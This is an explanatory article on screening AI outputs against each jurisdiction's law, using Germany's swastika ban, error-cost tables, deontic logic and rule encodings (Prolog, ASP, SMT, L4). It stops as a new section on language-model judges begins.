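# Checking AI outputs against the law of each jurisdiction: formal rules compared with language-model judgment

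## What it takes to check an AI output against the law

Legal screening of AI outputs means checking what an AI system produces against the law of the place where somebody receives it. A company that offers the same chatbot or image generator in many countries needs such a check because an output that is lawful in one country can be a criminal offence in another. An *output* is any text, image or answer the system produces. A *screener* is any system that clears, blocks or defers an output on legal grounds, before or after it reaches the user. A *norm* is a legal rule that obliges, forbids or permits something under stated conditions.

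Engineers check AI outputs against the law in two main ways. Some write the norms in a formal language and have a program work out the verdict, while others show the output to a language model and ask for its judgment. Some systems combine the two. How well any of these approaches works depends on what the screener has to get right, and "check" can refer to two rather different tasks.

### Is the answer correct, or is the output itself unlawful?

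A customer asks an airline's chatbot about a cancelled flight, and the chatbot replies, "you are owed a refund." To check whether this statement about a rule is correct, a screener needs the refund rule and the booking. The screener works out whether a refund is due and compares the result with the reply.

Now suppose an image generator draws a banned symbol, or a chatbot makes up a bribery charge against a named mayor. Either output may contain nothing about the law, but the screener still has to decide whether the law forbids producing it or passing it on.

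Checking an output for accuracy does not show whether providing it is an offence. In a country that reserves legal advice for licensed lawyers, even accurate legal advice from a chatbot may be an offence. A mistake about refunds by an airline's chatbot may cost the airline money without being a crime.

Skill at the first job also doesn't establish skill at the second. With a question about refunds, the screener knows the subject, can look up the rule, and can find the facts in a booking record. With a poster, the screener has to work out which of many norms might apply, and some of the relevant facts, such as who will see it and why, aren't in the picture. A model that can correctly recite the German ban on Nazi symbols and every exception to it may still fail to recognise a violation in an image.

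### A poster with a Nazi symbol

If a user asks an image generator for a poster with a swastika on it, the relevant norm in Germany is section 86a of the Criminal Code. In the official English version, Bohlander and Reusch's translation of the *Criminal Code* (2021), it is an offence to disseminate in Germany the symbols of certain organisations, including former National Socialist ones, or to use those symbols there publicly, in a meeting or in content that one disseminates. Making or stocking content containing these symbols for those purposes is also an offence. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison. "Symbols" include flags, insignia, uniforms, slogans and greetings, and anything similar enough to be mistaken for one of these.

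The offence does not require sympathy for Nazism. *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, describes the section as a taboo on using the symbols at all, in principle whatever the user's aims. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 18/8089*, a bill on the same section, explained that the section is meant to keep the organisations from reviving and the public from getting used to their emblems. It already described the internet as probably the most important channel for such symbols.

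The ban does not apply where the act serves civic information, resistance to unconstitutional activities, art or science, research or teaching, reporting on current or historical events, or "similar purposes". The courts have added an exception that is not in the statute. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, a symbol falls outside the ban if the picture expresses opposition to the organisation so plainly that a viewer grasps it at once. Crossed-out swastikas on merchandise for punks met that test. A drawing that merged the EU flag with a swastika and a cartoon of a soldier whose mirror image wore a swastika armband both failed, because the viewer had to think about them. Courts still use this test. *Israel-Kritik mit Swastika und Davidstern?* (Thaidigsmann, 2026) reports that a German appeal court applied it to swastikas in polemics against Israel.

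American law, by contrast, generally protects hateful speech. The city of St. Paul, Minnesota, once made it a misdemeanor to place a burning cross, a Nazi swastika or a similar symbol on property if the person had reason to know that it "arouses anger, alarm or resentment in others" on grounds such as race or religion. Oregon State University's *Speech and Expression* reprints the ordinance with the Supreme Court's opinion in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul*. The Court struck down the ordinance in 1992 as a violation of the First Amendment, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *R.A.V. v. St. Paul (1992)*. In 2017 the Court also struck down a federal bar on disparaging trademarks, by a vote of 8–0 according to SCOTUSblog's *Matal v. Tam*. The opinion, reproduced in Oxford University Press' *Matal v. Tam*, calls speech that demeans people by race or religion hateful and adds that American law protects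 even "the thought that we hate", though only four of the eight justices joined that part.

So the poster is generally protected speech in the United States. FindLaw's *Does the First Amendment Protect Threats and Hate Speech?* explains that true threats and fighting words are not protected. A swastika nailed to a particular family's door could therefore still be a crime. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a company can refuse to draw swastikas for anyone as a matter of its own policy. But a screener that reports an ordinary swastika poster as illegal in Ohio is wrong about the law.

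### Four steps, and how each can fail

To reach a verdict on the poster a screener must choose the applicable law, state the norm, find the facts and draw the conclusion.

Choosing which country's law applies seems easy when the user is in Munich, but harder when the user, the company and the audience are in three countries. In case 3 StR 88/14, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) acquitted a man on one count because he was in the Czech Republic when he put swastikas on an internet platform. The *Criminal Code* now also covers symbols that someone abroad disseminates so that they can be perceived in Germany, or makes available to the public there, provided the offender is a German national or has their livelihood in Germany. A screener that uses the older law would clear some posts that are now offences.

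An AI system can pick the wrong norm even within a single country. Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026), in *Automated Call for Action*, had a language model write reports on 74 emission incidents at two Dutch coke plants and cite the applicable permit conditions. The same steelmaker owns both plants, and their permits use much of the same vocabulary. With a standard search method, 58.1% of the reports cited conditions that bound the other plant. The figure fell to zero after the researchers added a step that took account of the plant. They also point out that "faithfulness", a common quality measure, can miss this error because it compares a report with whatever the search returned, even if that came from the wrong permit.

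A screener that has settled on German law can still misstate the norm. If its rule contains only section 86a and the listed exceptions, it leaves out the courts' limit for obvious opposition and may well block the punks' crossed-out swastika.

A checker must also establish the facts, which is harder in this area than it sounds. In 2024 Wilko Möller, a politician of the far-right AfD, had about 50 campaign posters put up in Frankfurt (Oder). *Final Court Ruling Against AfD Politician Over Hitler Salute Campaign Posters* (Ellerton, 2026) describes a man and a woman holding their arms at an angle to form a roof over three children on a sofa. Somebody had altered the man's arm in the photograph, and the pose was almost indistinguishable from a Hitler salute. A court fined Möller 11,600 euros under section 86a. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the appeal on 13 October 2026, having found no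 legal error to Möller's disadvantage, according to *Urteil gegen AfD-Politiker wegen Wahlplakats rechtskräftig* (Jüdische Allgemeine, 2026). A screener that searched the image only for swastikas would have missed the salute. Drawing a swastika slightly wrong also does little to avoid the ban, because the Federal Court of Justice judges similarity from the viewpoint of an observer who has no special knowledge and does not look closely (BGH, 2002).

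Some of the facts are not in the picture at all. Burhoff (2026), in *StGB III*, reports on a woman who posted a swastika sticker in a private chat group of twelve trainees. The appeal court in Oldenburg allowed her appeal. In a closed group of that kind, it held, posting counts as dissemination only if there are concrete signs that a recipient will pass the content on to a larger, uncontrollable circle, and the sender at least accepts this. The judge has to look at the size, make-up and purpose of the group and at the origin and type of the content. An image generator usually delivers its picture to one person. Whether anyone then disseminates it depends on what that person does next, and about all the screener has to go on is the request. (The word "poster" is a clue, since people make posters to hang them up.)

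The last step is to put the pieces together. Suppose a teacher in Hamburg wants the image for a history worksheet. A screener might fail only at this step, blocking the image because swastikas are illegal in Germany even after correctly recording that it shows a swastika, that a class will see it and that the purpose is teaching.

A screener that gets each of the four steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Its verdicts may be right somewhat more often than that, because one mistake can cancel another. For example, a screener that wrongly applies German law to a user in Ohio, and then wrongly decides that the poster is for teaching, will still reach the correct verdict and clear it. An accuracy score counts that verdict the same as one reached through correct steps, and it doesn't show an engineer which step to fix.

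### LLM judges, guard models and solvers

An *LLM judge* is a language model that receives an output, usually with the text of a rule, and returns a verdict after free-form reasoning. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) presents one built for Canadian and Quebec law. The model scores a text from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.80 or lower, the same model rewrites the text, up to three times, and a text that still fails goes to a human reviewer. On a test set of fifteen hand-labelled texts, the judge separated every conforming text from every non-conforming one. So small a test might not expose an oddity in the design. The model scores every text using the same summary of three passages from the legal corpus, without receiving the provision that the text might breach. Anything the judge gets right about a specific provision therefore probably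 comes from its training.

A *guard model* is a classifier, often a small language model trained for the purpose, that sorts prompts and outputs into fixed categories such as hate speech or weapons. It needs so little compute that it can run on every message. The categories usually come from a developer's content policy, and no statute uses them. A "hate symbol" label supplies at most one of the facts that section 86a requires.

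A *solver* is a program that derives what follows from a set of facts and an *encoding*, which is a version of a norm in a formal language that a program can execute. Given an encoding of section 86a and the facts that the image shows a swastika, that the user will display it publicly in Germany and that no exception applies, the solver will return "prohibited" every time. It cannot interpret the image itself, so it depends on a separate step, *fact extraction*, to turn the output and its context into the true-or-false statements that the encoding needs.

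In a *hybrid screener*, a language model extracts the facts and a solver applies the encoded norms, which is the last of the four steps. The encoder states each norm in advance, in a form that a lawyer can read and correct. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) reviews similar earlier work, in which researchers joined PROLEG, a logic-programming framework for Japanese legal reasoning, to deep-learning components that extract facts from text.

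### What the mistakes cost

A screener makes a *wrong clearance* when it lets through an unlawful or incorrect output, and a *wrong block* when it rejects a lawful or correct one. It can also decline to decide and send the case to a person or back for revision, which is a *deferral*. A deferral is not an error, but it takes someone's time.

Let w, b and d be the shares of all screened outputs that end in a wrong clearance, a wrong block and a deferral, and let W, B and D be what one of each costs. The expected cost per output is then

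E = w·W + b·B + d·D

The table applies the formula to three invented screeners. Each handles 1,000 outputs, 20 of them unlawful. Each deferral costs €0.50, and the human reviewer is always right.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Strict | Lenient | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clearances | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong blocks | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Deferrals | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Total cost if W = €100, B = €1 | **€160** | €610 | €250 |
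| Total cost if W = €5, B = €1 | €65 | **€40** | €60 |
| Total cost if W = €20, B = €2 | €140 | €140 | **€100** |

Each screener is cheapest in one row. The lenient screener is more accurate than the strict one, with 16 mistakes against 61 (98.4% accuracy against 93.9%), but it costs nearly four times as much when a wrong clearance means a criminal investigation. The strict screener is cheaper than the lenient one whenever a wrong clearance costs more than ten times as much as a wrong block. The deferring screener is cheapest in the bottom row only if a review costs less than €1. So one company may want different screeners, or different settings of the same one, for swastikas in Germany and for refund answers in Canada.

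Real systems can be just as lopsided. Nguyen and colleagues tested two LLM checkers on 200 constructed cases under a Japanese rule that limits the use of personal data to its stated purpose. One checker was a single model, and the other divided the work among several copies with separate roles. Both caught all 50 of the clear violations, but of the 50 clearly lawful cases, the single model passed 8 and the group passed 45. A test that counted only missed violations would have ranked the two checkers equally. If 980 of every 1,000 outputs were lawful, and all of those were as clear-cut as the ones in the test, the single model would block about 823 of them and the group 98. Both checkers used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

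## How formal rules express duties, exceptions and remedies

Before a solver can apply section 86a or an airline's refund policy, an engineer has to write the rule in a formal language. Ordinary if-then logic does not represent exceptions or violations well, and both are common in law.

### Two refund rules that contradict each other

Amazon offers a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, used it to turn Ryanair's refund policy into logic. The policy begins with a broad rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and the special cases come later. In simplified notation, two of the resulting rules were

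```
operated ∧ ¬travelled → ¬refund
denied_boarding → refund
```

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

In one test, an airline had refused to let a customer board, and the customer asked about a refund. The correct answer was yes. The general rule gives ¬refund because the flight operated and the customer did not travel, but the rule about boarding gives refund. Read literally, the two rules together imply that an airline never turns a passenger away from a flight that then leaves without them. The solver therefore returned "Impossible", meaning that the customer's circumstances contradict the rules.

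In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a solver that reasoned from contradictory premises could prove both that this customer is owed a refund and that they are not. Amazon's service checks the premises for contradictions before it checks the answer.

An engineer can repair the general rule by writing the exception into it:

```
operated ∧ ¬travelled ∧ ¬denied_boarding → ¬refund
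```

This fix works, but the engineer has to repeat it for every other special case in the policy, including any the airline adds later. An and colleagues found that the automatic translation repeatedly missed exceptions that were in a different part of the document. The repaired rule also needs more facts. With ten exceptions, it gives no answer until someone has established that none of them applies.

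### Chisholm's puzzle

Ordinary logic also has no way to express that something ought to be so when it is not. Suppose an engineer writes the German ban as ¬disseminate, and somebody then disseminates the poster. The facts now contradict the encoding, even though the person has only broken the law.

Deontic logic separates what is from what ought to be by adding an operator O, where Oa means "a is obligatory". A prohibition is a duty not to do something, O¬a, which logicians also write Fa. In the simplest systems, Pa ("a is permitted") means that there is no duty to refrain from a, ¬O¬a.

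The best-known system, standard deontic logic, grew out of a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, give its two main axioms:

```
K:  O(a → b) → (Oa → Ob)
D:  Oa → Pa
```

By K, if it is obligatory that a implies b, and a is obligatory, then b is obligatory too. By D, whatever is obligatory is permitted, so nobody can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Logicians usually explain Oa as true if a is true in all ideal worlds, where everybody does what the norms require.

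In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that this logic cannot handle. In outline they are:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

Nothing seems wrong with these sentences. They describe a man who has let his neighbours down and should at least not mislead them as well. With g for "goes" and t for "tells", the most literal translation is

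```
1.  Og
2.  O(g → t)
3.  ¬g → O¬t
4.  ¬g
```

Lines 1 and 2 give Ot by axiom K, and lines 3 and 4 give O¬t by ordinary if-then reasoning. So Jones both ought to tell them and ought not to tell them, which axiom D rules out.

Changing the translation doesn't help much. If line 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from line 4 alone, because ordinary logic counts an if-then statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1, because Jones goes in every ideal world, so the case in which he stays at home never arises. Either change makes the line redundant, though the original sentence added information. Dropping D doesn't help either, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. Jones still has two opposite duties, and in this family of logics, one such pair makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

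The puzzle matters here because many legal duties begin only when somebody breaks another duty. Fines, compensation and takedown orders are examples. Ideal worlds are a poor guide to these duties because nobody in an ideal world has done anything wrong.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic deals with both problems. According to *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming*, Donald Nute developed defeasible logic, in which one rule can overturn a conclusion that another supports. Other logicians later added duties and permissions. The definitions below follow *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012), except those of strict rules and breaches, which follow *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025).

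A *literal* is a simple statement or its negation, such as disseminate or ¬disseminate. The opposite of a literal q is written ∼q, so ∼¬disseminate is disseminate. A *modal literal* is a literal with O or P in front of it, and it may also have a "not" before the O or P.

An encoding has three parts: a set of facts F, a set of rules R, and a superiority relation >. The rules come in different strengths:

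- A *strict rule*, written a → q, has no exceptions. For example, swastika → symbol makes every swastika a symbol of a banned organisation.
- A *defeasible rule*, written a ⇒ q, holds by default and gives way to a stronger rule or an exception. A small letter shows what the rule produces: a ⇒O q makes q obligatory, and a ⇒P q makes it permitted.
- A *defeater*, written a ⇝ q, can stop a rule for ∼q from going through but proves nothing itself.

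The notation r2 > r1 means that rule r2 overrides rule r1 when both apply and they conflict. Whoever encodes the rules has to supply this ranking, usually from legal principles such as the priority of a specific rule over a general one.

Permissions need their own rules. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights and a sign that allows them. If an engineer wrote the sign as a duty that outranks the ban, drivers who reached it would have to make a U-turn.

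An act is *strongly* permitted if an explicit rule permits it, and *weakly* permitted if the solver can show that a ban on it cannot be proved. Most things people do are only weakly permitted, because no statute mentions them.

Now for the proofs. A rule is *applicable* if all its conditions hold, which means that its plain literals are facts and the solver has proved its modal ones. It is *discarded* if at least one condition fails. (In the 2025 version the plain literals may also come from other rules, such as the strict rule about swastikas.) A solver proves Oq if Oq is already among the facts, or if it can establish all of the following:

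1. The facts do not include O∼q, ¬Oq or P∼q.
2. At least one obligation rule for q is applicable.
3. Every rule for ∼q is either discarded or beaten. Any applicable, higher-ranked rule for q beats an obligation rule for ∼q. Only an applicable, higher-ranked *obligation* rule for q beats a permission rule or a defeater for ∼q.

It proves Pq if Pq is among the facts, or if:

1. The facts do not include O∼q or ¬Pq.
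2. At least one permission rule for q is applicable.
3. Every obligation rule for ∼q is either discarded or beaten by an applicable, higher-ranked rule for q.

A rule that permits ∼q does not block the conclusion that q is permitted (Pq), because the law can permit people both to vote and not to vote.

In the logic's notation, +∂O q means that the solver has proved Oq defeasibly. −∂O q means that it has shown that the conditions for such a proof cannot all hold, which is a firmer result than running out of time. Conclusions that rest only on facts and strict rules are tagged +Δ. Governatori and colleagues prove that the logic never concludes that the same act is both obligatory and forbidden, provided that the ranking has no cycles and the given facts don't already conflict.

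The refund policy now needs no repair:

```
r1: operated, ¬travelled ⇒ ¬refund
r2: denied_boarding ⇒ refund
r2 > r1
```

The passenger who was turned away gets the refund, because both rules apply and r2 outranks r1. A passenger who overslept gets nothing, because r2 does not apply. Adding a special case takes one new rule and one new ranking, and r1 stays unchanged. This would not work in ordinary logic, where an added fact can never cancel a conclusion.

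Encoders do not always take advantage of this. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had language models encode an Australian code for telephone companies. One version of a ban on closing complaints listed the absence of every exception among its conditions, although the existence of a complaint would have been enough.

The drawback is that somebody who forgets to mention that they were denied boarding is treated as if they weren't. In a screener, a missed fact can stop an exception from applying and cause an output to be wrongly blocked, with nothing in the proof to show that the fact was missing.

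Chisholm's sentences cause no trouble either:

```
c1: ⇒O g
c2: g ⇒O t
c3: ¬g ⇒O ¬t
fact: ¬g
```

The solver proves Og from c1. A duty to go doesn't establish that Jones goes, so the solver discards c2, applies c3, and concludes that Jones ought not to tell them. An engineer might instead write c2 as Og ⇒O t, so that the duty to go is enough to trigger it. Then c2 and c3 conflict. If c3 ranks higher, Jones still ought not to tell them. If neither rule ranks higher, the solver proves neither a duty to tell nor a duty not to tell. McNamara and Prakken describe a similar proposal by Nute, in which the duty to tell holds unless there is evidence that Jones has broken the duty to go.

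All this takes little computing time. Governatori and colleagues prove that a solver can find every conclusion of a finite encoding in time O(S), where S is the number of rules plus the number of occurrences of literals in the encoding. Doubling the encoding therefore roughly doubles the time. Their algorithm removes established facts from the conditions of rules and deletes any rule with a failed condition. When a rule has no conditions left and no undefeated opposing rule, the algorithm draws its conclusion and simplifies the remaining rules again. Each step shortens the encoding, which keeps the total time within O(S).

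The result covers the propositional case, in which rules contain no variables, so a rule about "any poster" has to be copied for each poster. A rule about any two of 1,000 users needs about a million copies. For a single image and a few dozen norms, this copying hardly matters.

### Duties that arise from a breach

A rule can also carry its remedy with it. In a rule a ⇒O b ⊗ c, the duty b comes first, and c becomes a duty if somebody breaks b. Chains can be longer, as in this invoice from Governatori and colleagues:

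```
invoice ⇒O pay_in_7_days ⊗ pay_5%_interest ⊗ pay_10%_interest
```

To prove a later duty in the chain, the solver must first prove that each earlier duty applied and was broken. It must then check that no counterargument defeats the later duty, as it would for any other duty.

Australia's consumer credit law gives a statutory example. It forbids credit business without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 units in the same section. Governatori and colleagues encode it as

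```
r1: ⇒O ¬credit_activity ⊗ 2000_penalty_units
r2: credit_licence ⇒P credit_activity
r2 > r1
```

They count someone who breaks the first duty but meets a later one as having complied with the norm to a lower degree. That is sensible for the invoice, because a customer who pays late with the agreed interest has done what the contract provides for. With three separate rules, the solver would record two breaches. But it is a bad way to read a criminal ban, because paying the fine does not make a swastika poster lawful. A screener should block any output that would break the first duty, even if the law provides a penalty for it, and use the rest of the chain to decide what to do after a mistake.

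After a breach, the original duty and the duty to remedy the breach both stand. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you ought to keep your promise to a friend and, once you have broken it, to apologise. Standard deontic logic combines these into a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it, which philosophers call the "pragmatic oddity". Defeasible deontic logic draws conclusions only about single literals, so it keeps the two duties separate. This is useful for a screener, which can report one duty as broken and the other as due.

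### The German ban, line by line

The poster from the previous section shows the parts working together. Let symbol mean that the picture contains a symbol of a banned organisation, and germany that the dissemination would fall under German law. On its own, the ban in section 86a is

```
r1: symbol, germany ⇒O ¬disseminate
```

With the facts symbol and germany, the proof runs as follows.

1. Both conditions of r1 are facts, so r1 is applicable.
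2. No rule supports the opposite conclusion, disseminate, so there is nothing to beat.
3. The solver proves O¬disseminate, and the screener blocks the poster.

The teaching exception adds a rule and a ranking:

```
r2: teaching ⇒P disseminate
r2 > r1
```

As long as teaching is not among the facts, r2 is discarded and the ban stands. Adding it changes the proof.

1. Both r1 and r2 are applicable.
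2. To prove the ban, the solver would need an obligation rule that outranks r2. There isn't one, so it concludes −∂O ¬disseminate.
3. To prove the permission, it needs a rule for disseminate that outranks r1. The rule r2 does.
4. The solver proves P disseminate, and the screener clears the poster.

If the encoder forgets the ranking, step 2 gives the same result but step 4 fails, because r2 no longer beats r1. The solver then proves neither a ban nor a strong permission. A screener that blocks only when it has proved a ban would clear the poster, while one that clears only when it has proved such a permission would hold it back. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins discuss a related conflict between a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, with neither ranked above the other. They argue that the law should then treat both courses as permitted,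 because a judge generally has to reach a decision. A screener can instead refer the case to a person.

The courts' exception for obvious opposition, which saved the punks' crossed-out swastikas, fits a defeater better than a permission, because it takes the symbol outside the ban altogether:

```
r3: obvious_opposition ⇝ disseminate
```

When the facts include obvious_opposition, the ban does not apply, but no rule explicitly permits the poster. It is lawful only in the weak sense that nothing prohibits it, as with a poster of a cat.

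Now suppose the law also required anybody who had disseminated such a poster to take it down. Section 86a contains no such duty, so this one is invented:

```
r1: symbol, germany ⇒O ¬disseminate ⊗ remove
```

If disseminate is added to symbol and germany, the solver proceeds like this:

1. It proves O¬disseminate as before.
2. The fact disseminate shows that somebody has broken this duty.
3. The rule r1 is therefore applicable to its next duty, remove.
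4. No rule supports ¬remove, so the solver proves O remove.

The table gives the verdicts for several sets of facts. Each row differs by one fact from some row above it.

| Facts | Is there a ban? | Is there a permission? | Is there a duty to remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| symbol, germany | Yes | No | No |
| symbol | No | Weak | No |
| symbol, germany, teaching | No | Strong | No |
| symbol, germany, disseminate | Yes, broken | No | Yes |
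| symbol, germany, disseminate, teaching | No | Strong | No |
| symbol, germany, disseminate, remove | Yes, broken | No | Yes, fulfilled |

The teacher who has already handed out the worksheet has no duty to collect it. The solver does not reach the second duty in r1 because there was no ban for the teacher to break.

These verdicts depend on what counts as a breach. The table uses the test from Cristani and colleagues, under which the solver must prove that somebody did the forbidden thing. The 2012 definition requires only that the facts fail to show compliance. Under that definition, the top row would include a duty to remove a poster even if nothing shows that anyone put it up. A screener would often run into this problem because it checks most outputs before anything has happened to them.

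### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

The attempt to run statutes as programs is older than this logic. Its best-known starting point is Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They translated a large part of the 1981 Act into the form of logic behind the programming language Prolog, having built the original version in the summer of 1983. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent is a citizen or is settled there. In a compact notation, their first attempt amounts to

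```
citizen(x) if born_in_uk(x), born_on(x, y), y ≥ commencement,
              parent(z, x), citizen_or_settled(z, y)
```

The letters are variables, so one rule covers every person, parent and date. To decide whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion, looks for facts that meet each condition, and asks the user for any that are missing.

The team repeatedly had to rewrite earlier rules when it reached later sections. One section provides that a man is the "father" only of his legitimate children. Under another, children become legitimate when their parents marry, so the rules had to record a date as well as the fact that somebody is a parent. The team treated vague conditions in the simplest way, by assuming that they hold and attaching them to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

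Exceptions depend on *negation as failure*, in which the program treats "not A" as true whenever it fails to prove A. This suits the Act's rule on abandoned babies, under which a newborn found in the country counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". It is riskier for other rules. The research project COHUBICOL describes the assumption as treating what is unknown as false, so the program could conclude that a person with a missing birth record was not born in the country.

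Prolog has no operators for duty or permission, so an encoder has to imitate them. Section 40 of the Act lets the Home Secretary take away a person's citizenship in certain cases, but forbids it unless the minister is satisfied that keeping that person as a citizen is not good for the public. Kowalski, in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, points out that an ordinary if-then rule gets this backwards. The program would hear that a minister had taken away somebody's citizenship and conclude that the minister must have been satisfied. Kowalski instead treats the prohibition as an *integrity constraint*, a condition that the program's conclusions must never violate. A simple transformation then builds it into the power itself:

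```
before:  may_deprive if B
after:   may_deprive if B and satisfied
```

An encoder can therefore write rules and exceptions separately, as the statute does, and let a program merge them. Kowalski left open whether this method could also handle duties to act.

### What other formal languages can express

Answer set programming (ASP) uses rules much like Prolog's, but the solver searches for whole sets of compatible conclusions, called answer sets. An exception is again something the program fails to prove, as in "prohibited if symbol, germany and not permitted". If nothing settles a conflict, an encoder can let the program return one answer set for each outcome. ASP has no built-in duties, but it does have weak constraints, which an answer set may violate for a penalty. The solver looks for the sets with the lowest total penalty, giving priority to the more important constraints. Weak constraints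 therefore suit norms that people can break, and *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) applies them to puzzles like Chisholm's. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids the contradiction in Chisholm's puzzle by writing norms as constraints. Governatori has also implemented defeasible deontic logic itself in ASP. In *Deontic Logic Reified*, Robaldo reports that ASP programs were the fastest in a comparison of legal reasoners, although the test cases were artificial. Robaldo also warns that lawyers find negation as failure hard to work with. They do better with a superiority relation, such as the one in PROLEG, because they only have to name the norms that override others.

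SMT solvers, which Amazon's service uses, look for values that satisfy a set of constraints, and they work best with numbers. An and colleagues give the example of a park with a low-season price, a discount for pensioners, a processing fee, prepaid credits and a tax. The solver showed that whether a pensioner with $35.40 can afford to get in depends on the credits. A visitor who buys 15 of them for $9 pays a total of $35.34. Defeasible deontic logic as defined above has no arithmetic and couldn't have found this. But plain SMT constraints have no ranked exceptions or duties. The encoder must write each exception into the conditions, as with the refund rules, and a label such as "refund is due" is just another true-or-false variable. If the airline fails to pay, the encoder needs another variable to record the breach and another rule for its consequences. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in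 Law* (2022) combines the two technologies. It processes rules from a legal language called L4 with both SMT solvers and ASP, and its ASP encoding is meant to match the legal text rule for rule.

Catala is a programming language for turning statutes into executable code. An and colleagues cite it for its use of defeasible reasoning, which lets a programmer state the general case and its exceptions, as statutes usually do. It suits laws that determine a result, such as the amount of a tax or a benefit. A programmer could use it to calculate a refund, or to define a yes-or-no value for whether section 86a forbids a poster. But Catala has no special operator for duties, so the programmer would have to define what a breach is and which remedy follows.

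LegalRuleML, by contrast, is designed for storing and exchanging rules. Cristani and colleagues describe it as independent of any one logic and mappable to several, including defeasible deontic logic. It can therefore record exceptions, rankings and duties, but it needs a separate solver to draw conclusions from them. Editing tools for it already exist, which helps when many people work on the same body of law. For their experiment, Cristani and colleagues had the participants write defeasible deontic logic directly, because LegalRuleML is wordier and harder to read.

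## Four views on who or what should give the verdict

Engineers can write section 86a in several of these languages, but people disagree about whether a screener should take its verdict from the encoding. The makers of L4 think it should. OpenAI has built models that read a written policy and judge the content themselves, while IBM researchers divide the work between a model and a solver. Some legal scholars object that turning a law into code changes what the law is.

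### Encoded rules should decide

The *rules-as-code* movement wants governments to publish laws in a form that computers can run. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) lists official programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany. Gorissen makes the most direct case for using this approach in a screener, in *From Vibes to Verification*. Gorissen is a co-founder of Legalese, the company behind L4.

Gorissen observes that language models became good at programming because programs give quick, unambiguous feedback. A model writes some code, a compiler shows whether it works, and the model improves. Legal assessments get no such feedback. An assessment may sound right, and even be right, but nobody can confirm it without asking a lawyer. Gorissen worries more about an assessment that sounds correct but misses one exception deep in a regulation than about invented court cases, which can be discovered by looking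 them up.

The remedy is to write the rule so that a computer can run it. Modelled on Gorissen's own example, a simplified German ban might look like this in L4:

```
GIVEN poster IS A Poster
DECIDE `the poster is prohibited` IF
    poster `shows a banned symbol`
    AND poster `will be disseminated in Germany`
    AND NOT poster `is for teaching`
```

A lawyer with no programming training can read this and object to it. Once the lawyer is satisfied, no language model is needed to interpret section 86a. The program takes the facts about a poster, returns yes or no, and lists which conditions were met and which weren't.

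An encoded rule always gives the same verdict on the same facts. Two teachers who want the same image for the same worksheet get the same answer, however they word the request. This matters because people generally expect the law to treat like cases alike. AI agents can also call the encoded rule as a service, so every agent in a company works from one version.

A solver can also show where its verdict came from. When Amazon's service returned "Impossible" for the airline passenger's case, it listed the two refund rules that clashed, and a person could compare both with the policy. AWS's *Prove it part 2* says every verdict the service reaches comes with a proof the user can inspect. The proof is only as good as the encoding and extracted facts it starts from. An LLM judge can cite a provision as well, but that provision may have had little to do with its verdict. An and colleagues object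 that such a judge is prone to the same kinds of mistakes as the model it checks.

Lawyers can also review an encoding before the first output arrives, and each correction then applies to every later case. According to *Confidently Wrong*, a program can prove, for some kinds of encoding, properties such as that the whole rule set is complete and free of contradictions. Amazon's service uses a solver to generate test cases from the encoding, so reviewers don't have to think of every awkward combination. Reviewers of an LLM judge can only test it on examples, and those results don't guarantee how it will judge other cases.

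Byron Cook, whose team at Amazon works on automated reasoning, argued for proof in an interview with Werner (2026), *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*. Cook said that a system acting for a bank needs to be trustworthy, unlike one that helps somebody write poetry. Its builders should specify what it may do and then prove that it stays within those limits. Cook also said that groups of people find it hard to agree on what their rules mean, and that laws often contain subtle contradictions that nobody notices until they try to reach agreement. A supporter of encoding could reply that this is a reason to encode early, because the contradictions would then come up in meetings with lawyers, before they led to disputes with customers.

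Some members of the rules as code movement have more modest aims. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, quotes Waddington, who doubts that rules as code is about automating legal decisions. Waddington sees it as useful for tasks such as helping drafters spot inconsistencies and readers follow cross-references. A screener that blocks a poster without human involvement goes well beyond such uses.

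It also needs facts, and L4 doesn't supply them. Legalese is working on software that turns a set of rules into a questionnaire. That suits someone applying for a benefit, but a company that generates a million images a day can't send out a questionnaire about each one.

### A language model should decide

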